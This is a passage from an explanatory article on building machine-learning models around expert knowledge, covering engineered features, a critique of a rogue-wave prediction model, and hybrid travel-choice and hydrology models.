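A network that receives only BMI cannot distinguish a person of 64 kilograms and 1.60 metres from one of 100 kilograms and 2.00 metres. Discarding such differences can reduce accuracy on familiar data and improve it on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) examines models that use computed features of a problem to choose an algorithm for it. Features based on ranks instead of values do not change under any transformation that preserves the order of the values. These features explained the least variance on the original test problems but scored highest in the selection task after the researchers transformed the problems.

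Errors in the expert's theory are more serious because training cannot correct them. If one side of the town lies downwind of a factory, distance to the centre does not distinguish that side from the other, and the model cannot learn the difference from more sales data unless another feature indicates direction.

Villar's group gives a historical example, the radiation from a perfectly black hot body. Suppose that a physicist supplies the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B, which relates temperature to energy. These four inputs involve four independent units, which leaves 4 − 4 = 0 dimensionless features. The only law with the right units is

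radiation = C × c k_B T / λ⁴

and training can adjust nothing but the number C. The formula works at long wavelengths and fails badly at short ones, because the list lacks Planck's constant, which Planck introduced around 1900. Adding it to the inputs creates one dimensionless feature and makes the correct law possible. A flexible network with raw wavelength and temperature as inputs could have fitted the measurements without Planck's constant, although it would not have explained them.

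The expert can also fix the form of a formula and let training choose its numbers. *INN* (2022) does this for rules in manufacturing, on the grounds that experts' thresholds are often not the best. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (2022) describes a layer that takes logarithms of its inputs, forms weighted sums and takes exponentials. With weights of 1 for log w and −2 for log h, the layer computes w/h², but training could settle on different weights, so the layer alone does not guarantee that the units cancel.

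### Do experts or networks make better inputs?

A network can also compute its own features from raw data, and several studies have compared this approach with hand-made features on the same task. *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It compared a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that received up to 557 features, such as measures of heart-rate variability, with a neural network that received the raw signal. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2026) compared 166 ECG features with networks that read the signal. For molecules, *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 24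 pretrained networks with fingerprints, which count small fragments of a molecule using a fixed procedure.

| Task | Training data | Expert-made inputs | Learned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six heart-rhythm disorders | 2.3 million ECGs | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Future atrial fibrillation | 807,000 ECGs | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Structural heart disease | 72,297 ECGs | 0.80 | 0.82 new network, 0.85 pretrained |
| Molecular properties | 25 datasets | 0.80 | 0.81 best network |

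A perfect score is 1 in every row. The first row uses a different measure from the others, so only scores within a row are comparable.

The ECG results suggest, but do not prove, that engineered features work best where cardiologists already know what to look for. Cardiologists have long diagnosed rhythm disorders from the intervals and shapes that these features describe. They normally diagnose structural disease with ultrasound, so there was less knowledge to put into ECG features. Zvuloni and colleagues also had their models estimate a patient's age, which is not a traditional use of an ECG, and the network was clearly better at this. For the two medical tasks, the engineered features needed much less data. The rhythm test contained only 827 recordings, so a difference of 0.01 means little. The two ECG studies also used different feature sets.

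Combining both kinds of input did not help much. In the Zvuloni study, adding the engineered features did not improve the network, which suggests that the network had already learned similar information. When Do and colleagues added seven standard values, including age and heart rate, to their best network, its score did not improve.

With molecules, expert knowledge mattered even for the networks. Praski and colleagues rated only one of the 24 networks as better than the main fingerprint, and a follow-up on 11 other datasets was inconclusive. The four networks that ranked above this fingerprint had all been trained to predict chemical descriptors designed by experts, so expert knowledge had moved from the inputs to the training task. But the benchmark kept the pretrained networks fixed, so it does not show how well they would perform with further training on each task.

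Learned inputs have the clearest advantage in images, text and sound, as Melchior (2022) notes in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features*. Nobody can write a good formula for a cat in terms of pixels. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) reports 64.81% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 using 1,281 hand-made features, while neural networks passed 90% years ago. The gap is smaller when the task is narrow and easy to describe. For scoring mirror symmetry in images, *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (2026) reports 0.83 for the best learned features and 0.80 for the best hand-made ones.

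Expert inputs also remain useful when conditions change. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) tested models of brain recordings on 11 diagnostic tasks. Simpler models often performed about as well as large pretrained networks, particularly when the clinical data differed from the training data.

Learned features can also serve as inputs to an additive model. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) takes 71 predictors from a pretrained ECG network. Adding them to seven clinical variables substantially improved two simpler baseline models. A doctor can plot the additive model's curve for each of the 71 predictors, but the horizontal axis is the output of another neural network.

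## How was a rogue-wave model built this way, and what did it show?

Oceanographers call a wave "rogue" when its height from crest to trough is more than twice the significant wave height of the surrounding sea. The significant wave height is four times the standard deviation of the water surface's height, or roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. Because the threshold is relative, a 50-centimetre wave is rogue when the significant wave height is 20 centimetres, just as a 20-metre wave is when it is 8 metres, as Häfner points out in the doctoral thesis *An Ocean of Data* (2022).

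In *Machine-guided discovery of a real-world rogue wave model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) used a neural network with additive modules to predict how likely rogue waves are. They chose the inputs from a diagram of suspected causes and trained 24 versions of the network. They then selected one and converted it into an equation that they could compare with existing wave theory.

Their data come from 158 buoys along the coasts of the United States, Hawaii and overseas US territories, which recorded 1.4 billion waves over a combined 700 years. To make this manageable, the researchers paired each description of the sea with the highest of the next 100 waves. That left 12.9 million data points, of which just over 100,000 contain a rogue wave. If p̂ is the probability of at least one rogue wave in 100, the probability for a single wave is

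p = 1 − (1 − p̂)^(1/100)

provided that rogue waves occur independently of one another. On average p̂ is about 0.8%, which makes about one wave in 13,000 rogue. The simplest theory, in which waves of nearly the same frequency pass through each other and add up, gives exp(−8), or one in 3,000. Real seas therefore produce only about a quarter as many rogue waves as that theory predicts.

### From suspected causes to feature groups

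A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from A to B wherever its designer believes that A causes B. At the top of the rogue-wave graph are winds, swell, currents and the shape of the seabed. They determine properties of the sea such as steepness, which drive physical effects such as wave breaking, which in turn produce or prevent rogue waves. The researchers took their inputs from the middle of the graph, because they had too little data on local winds, currents and the seabed. The main candidates were these:

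| Input | What it measures | Effects it influences |
|---|---|---|
| r, crest-trough correlation | How closely a trough matches the crest before it | Waves adding up |
| ε, steepness | Significant wave height relative to wavelength | Wave interactions, breaking |
| d, relative depth | Water depth divided by wavelength | Shallow-water effects, breaking |
| σ_θ, directional spread | Range of directions the waves travel in | Wave interactions, breaking |
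| σ_f, spectral bandwidth | Range of frequencies in the sea | Wave interactions |
| BFI, Benjamin-Feir index | Steepness relative to bandwidth, adjusted for depth | An instability that lets one wave draw energy from others |
| R, directionality index | Directional spread relative to bandwidth | The same instability and related interactions |

The crest-trough correlation, r, matters because a rogue wave needs both a high crest and a deep trough. In a sea with one dominant frequency, a deep trough follows a high crest, and r is close to 1. When many frequencies mix, waves can lose much of their height between a crest and the next trough, and r is lower.

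The version that the researchers finally chose has the form

log-odds of a rogue wave = b + f₁(r) + f₂(ε, d, σ_θ, σ_f)

Each module has three hidden layers. Models with more modules have narrower layers, which keeps the number of weights between hidden layers about the same.

The researchers chose these groups after trying several, because the graph did not determine them. Steepness, depth and directional spread each influence several effects, so one module per effect would have needed overlapping inputs. In the chosen grouping, only r has a module to itself. The four-feature module covers both wave interactions and breaking, so even a perfect version of it would not represent a single mechanism.

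The graph drew on earlier data analysis as well as theory. In a 2021 study of the same wave catalogue, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum had found that steepness and the Benjamin-Feir index were weak predictors, and that r was the best single one. They therefore already knew a good deal about which variables predict rogue waves when they gave r its special place.

The groups also share underlying data, as BMI and height do. All the inputs of the chosen model except directional spread are calculated from the sea's frequency spectrum, and d also depends on water depth. A change in the weather that narrows the spectrum can change both r and σ_f, and therefore the outputs of both modules. The structural claim holds for the five computed inputs but not for the underlying spectrum.

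### Does the relation survive retraining?

Even with inputs restricted to suspected causes, training can still find the wrong relation between them and rogue waves. To look for signs of this, the researchers borrowed an idea from *invariant causal prediction*, a method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. A model that has captured how the causes produce the outcome should learn the same relation when it is retrained under different conditions. The relation should change if the model relies on a correlation that holds only under some conditions.

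Suppose that x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂:

y = x₁ + noise

x₂ = y + noise

Both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best straight line for predicting y from x₁ has a slope of 1 however much x₁ varies. For predicting y from x₂, the best slope is Var(y) / (Var(y) + 1). Raising the variance of x₁ from 1 to 4 raises the variance of y from 2 to 5, and this slope from 0.67 to 0.83. Both features are useful for prediction, but only the slope for x₁ stays the same when conditions change. The estate agent's location module failed a test of this kind when its penalty for distance shrank on retraining after the city renovated the houses on the outskirts.

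The researchers set aside 40% of the data and formed 14 overlapping subsets of it, such as winter, Southern California and water deeper than 1,000 metres. They retrained each model on each subset, and on all the set-aside data, and compared the retrained model's predictions for that data with the original model's. The *invariance error* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions, in log-odds. A value of 0.113, for example, means that retraining typically changes the predicted odds by about 12%.

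The invariance error is a useful warning sign but an imperfect measure of causation, because a high error may reflect a shortage of data. The data include 25 million waves from seas with low directional spread, or 250,000 data points. At the average rate, only about 2,000 of those waves are rogue waves, so few that a network with many inputs could change on retraining by chance alone.

A low error can also mislead. Selecting seas by a feature the model already receives does not change the true probability of a rogue wave for any given set of inputs, whether or not the feature causes anything. Four of the 14 subsets were selected by inputs of the chosen model: high steepness, low directional spread, high directional spread, and a high Ursell number, which is a function of two inputs, steepness and relative depth. The model could therefore be stable on those four without having learned a causal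 relation, so its stability there is not evidence of one.

In their methods, Häfner and colleagues look for an "approximately causal" model. They write that measurement errors and unobserved causes make training unlikely to find the true causal structure. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that the model respects the causal structure and can therefore generalize to unseen physical regimes.

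### Choosing one of 24 models

The researchers also gave every model a *prediction score*, the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, minus the same average for a baseline that always predicts the subset's overall rate. A score of zero means the model did no better than the baseline. On the scale of the next table, a perfect forecast would score roughly 450, judging from the average rate. The best of the 24 models scored 6.60. Even a good model of this kind mostly estimates when rogue waves are more or less likely, because whether one occurs also depends on chance.

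| Model | Feature groups | Prediction score (× 10⁴) | Invariance error (× 10²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {r} | 4.51 | 8.23 |
| 9 | {ε, d, R} | −0.13 | 24.80 |
| 12 | {r} {ε, d} {BFI, R} | 5.41 | 11.10 |
| 15 | {r, R} {ε, d, R} | 5.62 | 11.00 |
| 17 | {r} {ε, d} {BFI, σ_f, σ_θ} | 5.85 | 11.80 |
| 18 | {r} {ε, d, σ_f, σ_θ} | 6.06 | 11.30 |
| 20 | {r, ε, d, σ_θ, ν} | 6.18 | 12.80 |
| 23 | 8 features in one module | 6.60 | 17.00 |
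| 24 | 11 features in one module | 6.51 | 19.50 |

(The ν in model 20 is another measure of spectral bandwidth.)

Model 9, which left out r, predicted slightly worse than the baseline and changed the most on retraining. Among the other models, those with more inputs tended to predict better but be less stable. The researchers take this as evidence that complex models rely on more non-causal connections, although the shortage of rogue waves in the smaller subsets could produce the same pattern.

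The researchers chose model 18 because switching to a model with either a better prediction score or a lower invariance error seemed to lose more than it gained. Compared with model 18, model 23 improves the prediction score by 9% but has a 50% higher invariance error, while model 15 reduces the invariance error by 3% but lowers the score by 7%. No rule determines how much accuracy to give up for a given amount of stability, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of selection is still manual. Model 18 was among the five best predictors on buoys that they had kept out of both training and selection.

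### Where the data disagreed with the forecasters

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) already issues a rogue-wave forecast. The theory behind it combines steepness with depth for one kind of wave interaction, and the Benjamin-Feir index with the directionality index for another. Model 12 has a module for each of these pairs, plus one for r, which the ECMWF forecast does not use. It predicted less well than model 18, scoring 5.41 against 6.06, but was about as stable.

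In the table, replacing R with the two spread measures σ_f and σ_θ (model 17) recovers 0.44 of the missing 0.65. Merging the two groups of nonlinear effects (model 18) recovers the remaining 0.21. Most of the loss therefore came from using R, a derived input, and the rest from putting the nonlinear effects in separate modules.

The data contradicted the theory that the forecast follows, which other experts had already doubted. Häfner and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the Benjamin-Feir index predicted rogue waves poorly in realistic seas, probably because the theory behind it makes strong assumptions, such as that all waves travel in one direction.

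### Did splitting the inputs help?

The published table has no version of model 18 with the same five features in a single module. The closest is model 20, which predicts slightly better (6.18) but has a higher invariance error (12.8). Model 20 also uses a different measure of bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting the features between modules made model 18 more stable.

Models 17 and 18 can be compared because they receive the same information, even though their inputs have different names. The Benjamin-Feir index is calculated from steepness, depth and σ_f. Model 18 can represent everything that model 17 can, but it does not separate the two groups of nonlinear effects. Removing that separation improved both scores, which suggests that the two groups should be modelled together.

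The division of Model 17 into modules is also not unique. Multiplying the Benjamin-Feir index by σ_f gives a quantity that depends only on steepness and depth. Any function of that quantity can move from the module {BFI, σ_f, σ_θ} to the module {ε, d} without changing any predictions. Someone who interprets the two modules as separate types of wave interaction could therefore reach a different conclusion after every training run.

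The most direct test of splitting is in Häfner's thesis, which contains an earlier draft of the study. The draft compares four ways of grouping r, steepness, depth and the directionality index. The calibration error in the last column measures the gap between predicted and observed log-odds. These scores can't be compared with the published ones because the researchers later changed the subsets and some of the training settings.

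| Feature groups in the draft | Prediction score (× 10⁴) | Invariance error (× 10²) | Calibration error (× 10²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r, ε, d, R} | 5.98 | 8.60 | 2.96 |
| {r, R} {ε, d, R} | 5.87 | 8.63 | 3.62 |
| {r, R} {ε, d} | 5.77 | 9.19 | 4.46 |
| {r} {ε, d, R} | 5.67 | 9.24 | 4.67 |

The single module was best on all three measures, followed by the overlapping groups and then the two strict partitions. If splitting had removed harmful non-causal interactions, the invariance error should have fallen, but it rose. The differences are small, and the table gives one value per model without a range over repeated runs, so this doesn't prove that splitting does harm. Other comparisons in the draft were less consistent. Splitting {r, R, Ursell number} into {r, R} and {Ursell number, R} lowered the invariance error from 7.99 to 7.49, while the same kind of split with the Benjamin-Feir index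 raised it from 7.75 to 8.20. Both splits slightly reduced the prediction score.

In the draft, Häfner chose the model with overlapping groups over the single module because it allowed fewer interactions and was therefore simpler. Simplicity is a reasonable thing to prefer in a model that people need to interpret, but it doesn't show that the split makes the model more causal.

The choice of groups also affected what the researchers reported about the ocean. The draft describes a strong interaction between r and the directionality index as perhaps its most surprising finding, and suggests that linear wave theory may need a correction for direction. It also mentions that the network might be using direction to correct noisy measurements of r. In the published model, r has its own module, so the model cannot represent an interaction between r and directional spread. A reader might conclude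 that the two effects are independent, but the researchers built in that independence when they chose the groups.

The missing comparison would take little computing time. The researchers trained and tested one model in about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Häfner's published code, *rogue-wave-discovery*, repeats all 24 experiments in about two days on a 16-core machine.

### Turning the network into an equation

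The r module can be plotted as a curve, but the four-feature module is still a small black box. The researchers examined it with plots of accumulated local effects, which add up how the prediction responds to small changes in a feature at realistic values of the others. Steeper seas had a higher risk in deep water and a lower risk in very shallow water. The researchers think breaking probably causes the shallow-water effect by removing the tallest waves.

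They then used *symbolic regression*, a search through possible equations, to replace the whole network with a formula. The program they used, PySR, starts with a large collection of formulas made from constants, inputs and simple operations such as addition, division, logarithms and square roots. It keeps the formulas that fit best, changes parts of them at random, recombines them and repeats. It then lists the best formulas at different levels of complexity. They fitted the formulas to the network's predictions rather than to the wave records, and gave less weight to predictions that the network was unsure about.

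The researchers picked the final formula by hand. They required it to contain all five inputs and at least two terms with steepness, because steepness acts through several causal paths. The result for the probability of a rogue wave is

P = exp[−12 + 3.8r − ½ log σ_θ + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε / (d σ_f)]

with directional spread in radians. One of the most dangerous seas in the study had r = 0.88, a directional spread of 13° (0.227 radians), ε = 0.008, d = 0.6 and σ_f = 0.14. The terms with r and the constant add up to −8.66, the directional spread contributes +0.74, and the remaining terms contribute about −0.11. The total is close to −8.02, so P is 0.00033, or one wave in 3,000. The network gives the same probability. It is also the probability from the simplest theory, which the researchers found to be an upper limit for real seas. At the other extreme, their network's predictions fell to one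 in 100,000.

The equation was almost as accurate as the network. On unseen buoys, both predicted better than four theoretical formulas in every subset except seas with long waves in shallow water. The comparison somewhat favours the trained models, since they could also learn the systematic errors of this type of buoy. The equation has only five terms, each of which other oceanographers can test.

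The Niels Bohr Institute claimed in *AI finds formula on how to predict monster waves* that all the intermediate calculations in the researchers' algorithm are transparent. That is fair for the equation but not true of the network. Dividing the network into two modules did not make all its calculations transparent, which is why the researchers needed the equation.

### Does the r term match the theory?

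The r module is supposed to represent waves adding up, and a theory of that process exists. Tayfun's formula for the probability that a wave exceeds h times the significant wave height is approximately

P = exp(−4h² / (1 + r))

For rogue waves, h = 2, so

log P = −16 / (1 + r)

At r = 1 this equals −8. Its slope is 16 / (1 + r)², which is 4 at r = 1. The straight line that touches the curve there is

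−8 + 4(r − 1) = −12 + 4r

The learned term is −12 + 3.8r. Häfner and colleagues call this an important sanity check because it shows their model can rediscover existing theory from data alone.

The agreement is good near r = 1, but many seas have a much lower r. According to the researchers, r accounts for roughly a tenfold variation in risk. With a coefficient of 3.8, that requires r to vary by about 0.6. Further from 1, the straight line is no longer a good approximation to Tayfun's formula:

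| r | Tayfun: −16 / (1 + r) | Straight line: −12 + 4r | Learned: −12 + 3.8r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| 0.8 | −8.9 | −8.8 | −9.0 |
| 0.6 | −10.0 | −9.6 | −9.7 |
| 0.4 | −11.4 | −10.4 | −10.5 |

When r rises from 0.4 to 0.8, Tayfun's formula multiplies the risk by about 13, but the learned term multiplies it by only 4.6. A fuller version of the formula in Häfner's thesis includes a correction factor that lowers the theoretical figure to about 9, still about twice the learned one.

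The flatter slope has several possible explanations. Errors in measuring r would weaken its apparent effect. The four-feature module might account for some of that effect, since σ_f also describes the spectrum. PySR may have returned a line because a fraction would have made the formula more complicated. Or Tayfun's formula may exaggerate the effect in real seas, in which case the model's formula would be a correction to the theory rather than a rediscovery of it. The researchers' comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

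Still, this is better evidence that the module represents its mechanism than its label is. The learned effect has the right direction, is the largest in the model, and has about the right slope where the straight-line approximation is valid. Few modules are tested even this far, because the test requires a theory of the individual mechanism, and the module may be unnecessary if such a theory already exists.

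### The terms without a theory

The rest of the equation is harder to interpret. The term −½ log σ_θ raises the predicted probability of rogue waves when the waves travel in similar directions, but no existing quantitative theory contains it. It also becomes infinite as the directional spread σ_θ approaches zero. The researchers note that (1 − σ_θ) / (1 + σ_θ) is within about 5% of it for spreads between 20° and 90° and stays finite at zero. The data therefore support the general shape of the effect but not a particular law.

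When waves are gentle, the term −√ε lowers the predicted risk as steepness increases. This might be due to wave breaking or an artefact of the sensor. If it is an artefact, part of the four-feature module describes the buoy rather than the ocean and would be wrong for another instrument. Retraining on winter waves or deep water would not reveal the problem if all the buoys had the same error.

In the last term, the wavelength cancels out of ε/d, leaving the significant wave height divided by the water depth. This ratio is central to the theory of shallow-water waves, so the term makes physical sense. But existing theory usually combines the bandwidth in the term's denominator with directional spread, and the researchers suspect the term is incomplete.

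The published tests do not show whether each module would stay the same if the model were retrained. The invariance error compares total predictions, not f₁ and f₂ separately. The uncertainty estimates come from weights recorded during the last 50 passes through the data in one training run, so they do not cover different random starts. Because the inputs are correlated, plotting f₁ and f₂ separately after each retraining would have been a more direct check.

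### What other studies of r have found

Later work gives some support for r's importance. A thesis on the Northeast Pacific, *A probabilistic prediction of rogue waves from a spectral WAVEWATCH III*, finds that r has the highest correlation with rogue-wave probability and that the Benjamin-Feir index has little predictive power. In *A probabilistic prediction of rogue waves*, Gemmrich, Cicon and colleagues report that an operational wave model can forecast r with moderate accuracy, so r could be used in warnings. These results are not fully independent of the 2023 study, which Gemmrich co-wrote and which also used buoys along the US Pacific coast.

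Researchers at the University of Maryland took a black-box approach to a different task, training a neural network to distinguish waves that precede a rogue wave from waves that do not (*New Tool Predicts Rogue Waves Up to Five Minutes in Advance*, 2024). The tool is meant to give warning, and a ship's crew with five minutes to prepare has little use for a breakdown by mechanism.

*Rogue Wave Indicators from Global Models and Buoy Data* (2025) uses records from four buoy stations in the same wave catalogue to argue that the value of r alone is a poor indicator. It argues that rogue waves usually follow a sharp drop in r below 0.5 and a rapid recovery above 0.6. If this pattern is real, a model that receives only the current value of r lacks useful information about how r changed beforehand. One reviewer objected that Häfner and colleagues had not claimed a threshold at 0.6, only that rogue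 waves become more frequent as r increases and can occur at any value. The reviewer also asked how many such drops had occurred without a rogue wave, a count the preprint did not include.

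## How can a network be built around an equation experts already trust?

The rogue-wave researchers trained a network first and looked for an equation afterwards. Researchers in travel and hydrology often start with an equation, because experts in these fields have used the same formulas for decades. A *hybrid model* combines such a formula with a neural network. The designer can add the network's output to the formula's result, or use the network to supply numbers the formula needs.

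### A formula for travel choices

Suppose a traveller can choose between a train and a car. A discrete choice model gives each option a *utility*, a number for how attractive the option is to that person. In a simple version,

V = β_time × time + β_cost × cost

The coefficients β_time and β_cost are normally negative, because people dislike long and expensive trips. The model adds a random part to V for everything that nobody recorded, and assumes that the traveller takes the option with the highest total. Under the usual assumption about the random part, this gives the *multinomial logit* model:

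probability of option i = e^(V_i) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + …)

With two options, V₁ − V₂ is the log-odds of choosing the first.

If β_time is −0.03 per minute and β_cost is −0.06 per Swiss franc, a train trip that takes 60 minutes and costs 20 francs has a utility of −1.8 − 1.2 = −3. A car trip that takes 40 minutes and costs 30 francs has the same utility, −1.2 − 1.8 = −3, so the traveller chooses each with a probability of 50%. Cutting the train fare by 5 francs raises the train's utility by 0.3 and the probability of choosing it to 57%.

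The ratio of the coefficients is the *value of time*. One extra minute lowers utility by 0.03, and a discount of half a franc makes up for it, so this traveller values time at 0.5 francs per minute, or 30 francs per hour. Transport planners use this number to decide, for example, whether a faster railway line is worth its price, so they need the coefficients to be right, which good predictions alone do not guarantee.

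### Adding a network to the formula

Age, income and the purpose of the trip also affect people's choices, but experts rarely know the form of these effects. A wrong guess can distort the coefficients for time and cost. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, therefore split the utility into two parts:

V = f(X; β) + r(Q; w)

Here f is the usual formula with coefficients β, and X contains the features that experts want to interpret, such as time and cost. The term r is a fully connected network with weights w. It takes the remaining features Q and returns one number for each travel option. Training adjusts β and w together. The researchers call this model the Learning Multinomial Logit, or L-MNL.

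X and Q must not overlap. If travel time t belonged to both, its effect on utility would be

∂V/∂t = ∂f/∂t + ∂r/∂t

and β_time would be only the first of these two terms. A network can easily represent a straight line, so training could change β_time from −0.03 to −0.01 and let the network subtract the missing 0.02 × t. Every prediction would stay the same, but the value of time would fall from 30 francs per hour to 10. Keeping time out of Q makes ∂r/∂t zero, and β_time is then the whole effect of time. It is the same problem as the garage that both of the estate agent's modules received.

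### Does the split recover the right coefficients?

Sifringer and colleagues tested this on artificial choices, for which they knew the true utility:

V = −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc

Each of the 100 runs of the experiment used 1,000 synthetic choices for training and 200 for testing. L-MNL used p, a and b in its formula and q and c in its network. The plain logit model used all five features, but not the product qc.

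| Model | Error in the coefficient of p | Error in the ratio of p to a | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 6.4% | 10.8% | 77% |
| Plain logit | 26.7% | 15.5% | 66% |
| Formula and network with the same inputs | 60% | 460% | 75% |
| L-MNL | 7.1% | 11.3% | 76% |

With shared inputs, the model predicted almost as well as L-MNL, but its coefficients were useless. Someone who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to distrust the coefficients.

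The plain logit model got individual coefficients badly wrong but their ratio roughly right. The model treats the missing product qc as extra randomness. Because the formula fixes the spread of the random part, the model can only represent more randomness by shrinking all its coefficients, and the shrinkage largely cancels in a ratio. The value of time is such a ratio, so L-MNL improved its estimate less than one would expect from the errors in individual coefficients.

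In a harder test, the researchers took real survey answers and simulated choices using a strongly nonlinear utility. The true coefficients were −1 for time and −2 for cost. Plain logit estimated −0.65 and −1.63, which also distorts the ratio between them, while L-MNL estimated −1.01 and −1.99. Both tests gave L-MNL an advantage because the simulated utilities were sums of a simple formula and an unknown function of other features, as the model assumes.

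Different names for the inputs are not enough. When the researchers made q increasingly similar to p, L-MNL stayed about as accurate as the true formula up to a correlation of 0.4, and more accurate than plain logit up to 0.8. They advise modellers to check for strong correlations between X and Q. (Whether a network can override the equation next to it is a larger question, which needs its own tests.)

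The order of training also affects the estimated coefficients. In another experiment, fitting the formula first and adding the network afterwards improved the predictions but left the coefficients at their plain logit values. Training both parts together gave coefficients of −1.95 and 1.0, close to the true values of −2 and 1.

### What happened with real travellers

In 1998, researchers asked Swiss travellers to choose between a car, a train and the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. Sifringer and colleagues trained their models on 7,234 of the answers and tested them on another 1,802. For each model, the table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) it assigned to the option people chose, and the value of time. Both columns come from simple arithmetic on the published results.

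| Model | Probability of the actual choice | Value of time (francs per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 45% | 1.93 |
| Plain logit with all available features | 48% | 1.25 |
| Formula and network with the same inputs | 50% | 1.28 |
| L-MNL with the full expert formula | 52% | 1.13 |
| L-MNL with only time, cost and frequency in the formula | 54% | 1.06 |

The paper calculates "value of time" by dividing the cost coefficient by the time coefficient, which inverts the usual ratio. Its figure rises from 0.52 to 0.94, but the amount people would pay to save a minute falls by almost half. A planner who used the inverted figures would draw the opposite conclusion about the value of a faster train.

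A plain logit model given all the features also produces almost four fifths of this fall. Most of the correction may therefore come from the additional information about travellers rather than from the neural network. Nobody knows these travellers' true value of time, so the data can't show which estimate is best.

Other coefficients depended heavily on which inputs the network received. In plain logit, more luggage made people less likely to take the car, with a coefficient of −0.114. In L-MNL with the full expert formula, the coefficient was +0.116. Both estimates are readable and statistically significant, but they imply opposite effects.

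A small dataset made the expert formula more valuable. Optima, another Swiss survey, had only 1,089 answers for training. L-MNL with a detailed expert formula predicted 79.2% of the test choices correctly, against 76.7% for plain logit, a difference of about seven answers. When the researchers moved most of the expert's features into the network, the model learned peculiarities of the training answers (overfitting) and did poorly on new ones. A black-box network reached 81.3%, but its results varied more from run to run.

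### Letting a network supply the coefficients

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that L-MNL's separation of inputs rules out effects that probably exist. Because L-MNL adds f and r, no feature in Q can change the effect of a feature in X. If income goes to the network, income can change how attractive the train is overall, but the model still assigns rich and poor travellers the same value of time.

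An expert can write such an interaction into the formula by hand. The Optima formula, for example, uses cost divided by income, while the network also receives income. The cost coefficient can still be interpreted because cost is not in Q. But the effect of income is split between the formula and the network, just as the effect of weight was split between two modules in the BMI example.

Han and colleagues instead use the network to calculate the coefficients. Their TasteNet-MNL passes the characteristics z of a person through a network, called TasteNet, and puts the results into the formula:

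V = β_time(z) × time + β_cost × cost + …

The network might return a time coefficient of −0.045 per minute for a business traveller and −0.015 for a student. With a cost coefficient of −0.06 per franc, the business traveller values an hour at 45 francs and the student at 15. Income can now affect the value of time without the designer having to specify how.

Time and cost are not inputs to the network, so it can't absorb their effects as it could in the overlapping version of L-MNL. The coefficients for one type of traveller are identifiable if enough travellers of that type face different combinations of time and cost. For rare types, the network has to generalize from other travellers, and the data constrain the coefficients less.

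Han and colleagues also restrict the sign of some coefficients. If the network's last layer produces a number s, the model uses −e^(−s) as the coefficient, which is negative for every s, though its size can still be wrong. The model therefore can't predict that any traveller, including one outside the survey, prefers a delay. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which ordinary neural networks gave values of time that were negative, zero or infinite.

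On 14,000 artificial choices, TasteNet-MNL recovered individual values of time with an average error of 0.3%. Two logit models that left out some interactions were off by about 10%. For 200 new people with a wider spread of incomes, TasteNet-MNL had an error of 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for a logit model with the true formula. As in the L-MNL experiments, the true utility had the form that the model being tested assumes.

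### Two models, one survey, opposite corrections

TasteNet-MNL also predicted the Swissmetro answers better than logit, getting 70.3% of the test choices right, against 67.8% for a logit model with every pairwise interaction between a traveller's characteristics and the features of the trip. But it moved the estimated value of time in the opposite direction from L-MNL. Compared with the simplest logit model Han and colleagues fitted, the average rose from 1.34 to 2.33 francs per minute for train travel and from 1.02 to 1.69 for car travel.

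Han and colleagues trust the new values because the model predicts better. L-MNL also predicted better than its baseline, so the same reasoning would support a lower value of time. The two studies kept somewhat different sets of answers and started from different formulas, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Another likely reason is that Han and colleagues fixed the cost coefficient at −1 to read the value of time directly from the time coefficient. The logit formula already fixes the spread of the random part, so fixing the cost coefficient too assumes how strongly people react to prices. A model that explains choices better attributes less to chance, and all its coefficients normally grow, as the time and cost coefficients did in L-MNL. If the cost coefficient has to stay at −1, only the time coefficient can grow, and the estimated value of time rises even if people's willingness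 to pay has not changed.

The improvements in prediction may also be overstated. Each person in the survey made nine choices, and both studies appear to have split the data by choice instead of by person. A flexible network could then recognize a traveller from the combination of age, income and other characteristics, and use that person's choices in the training data to predict their choices in the test data, which wouldn't help it predict a new traveller's choices.

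### Keeping account of the water

Hydrologists have formulas with many more steps. HBV, a model from the 1970s, treats a river basin as a set of stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. For each day, it adds rain and melted snow, removes evaporation and passes some water on to the river. In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* (2022), Feng, Liu and colleagues kept this structure and used a neural network to supply its parameters.

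One equation determines how much of the day's water runs through the soil towards the river:

share passed on = (soil water / soil capacity)^β

Suppose the soil can hold 200 millimetres of water, contains 100, and receives 20 millimetres of rain. With β = 2, the share of rain that flows on towards the river is (100/200)² = 0.25, so 5 millimetres flow on and 15 stay in the soil. If 3 millimetres evaporate, the soil ends the day with 100 + 20 − 5 − 3 = 112 millimetres. A different β would send more or less water to the river, but the amounts would still add up.

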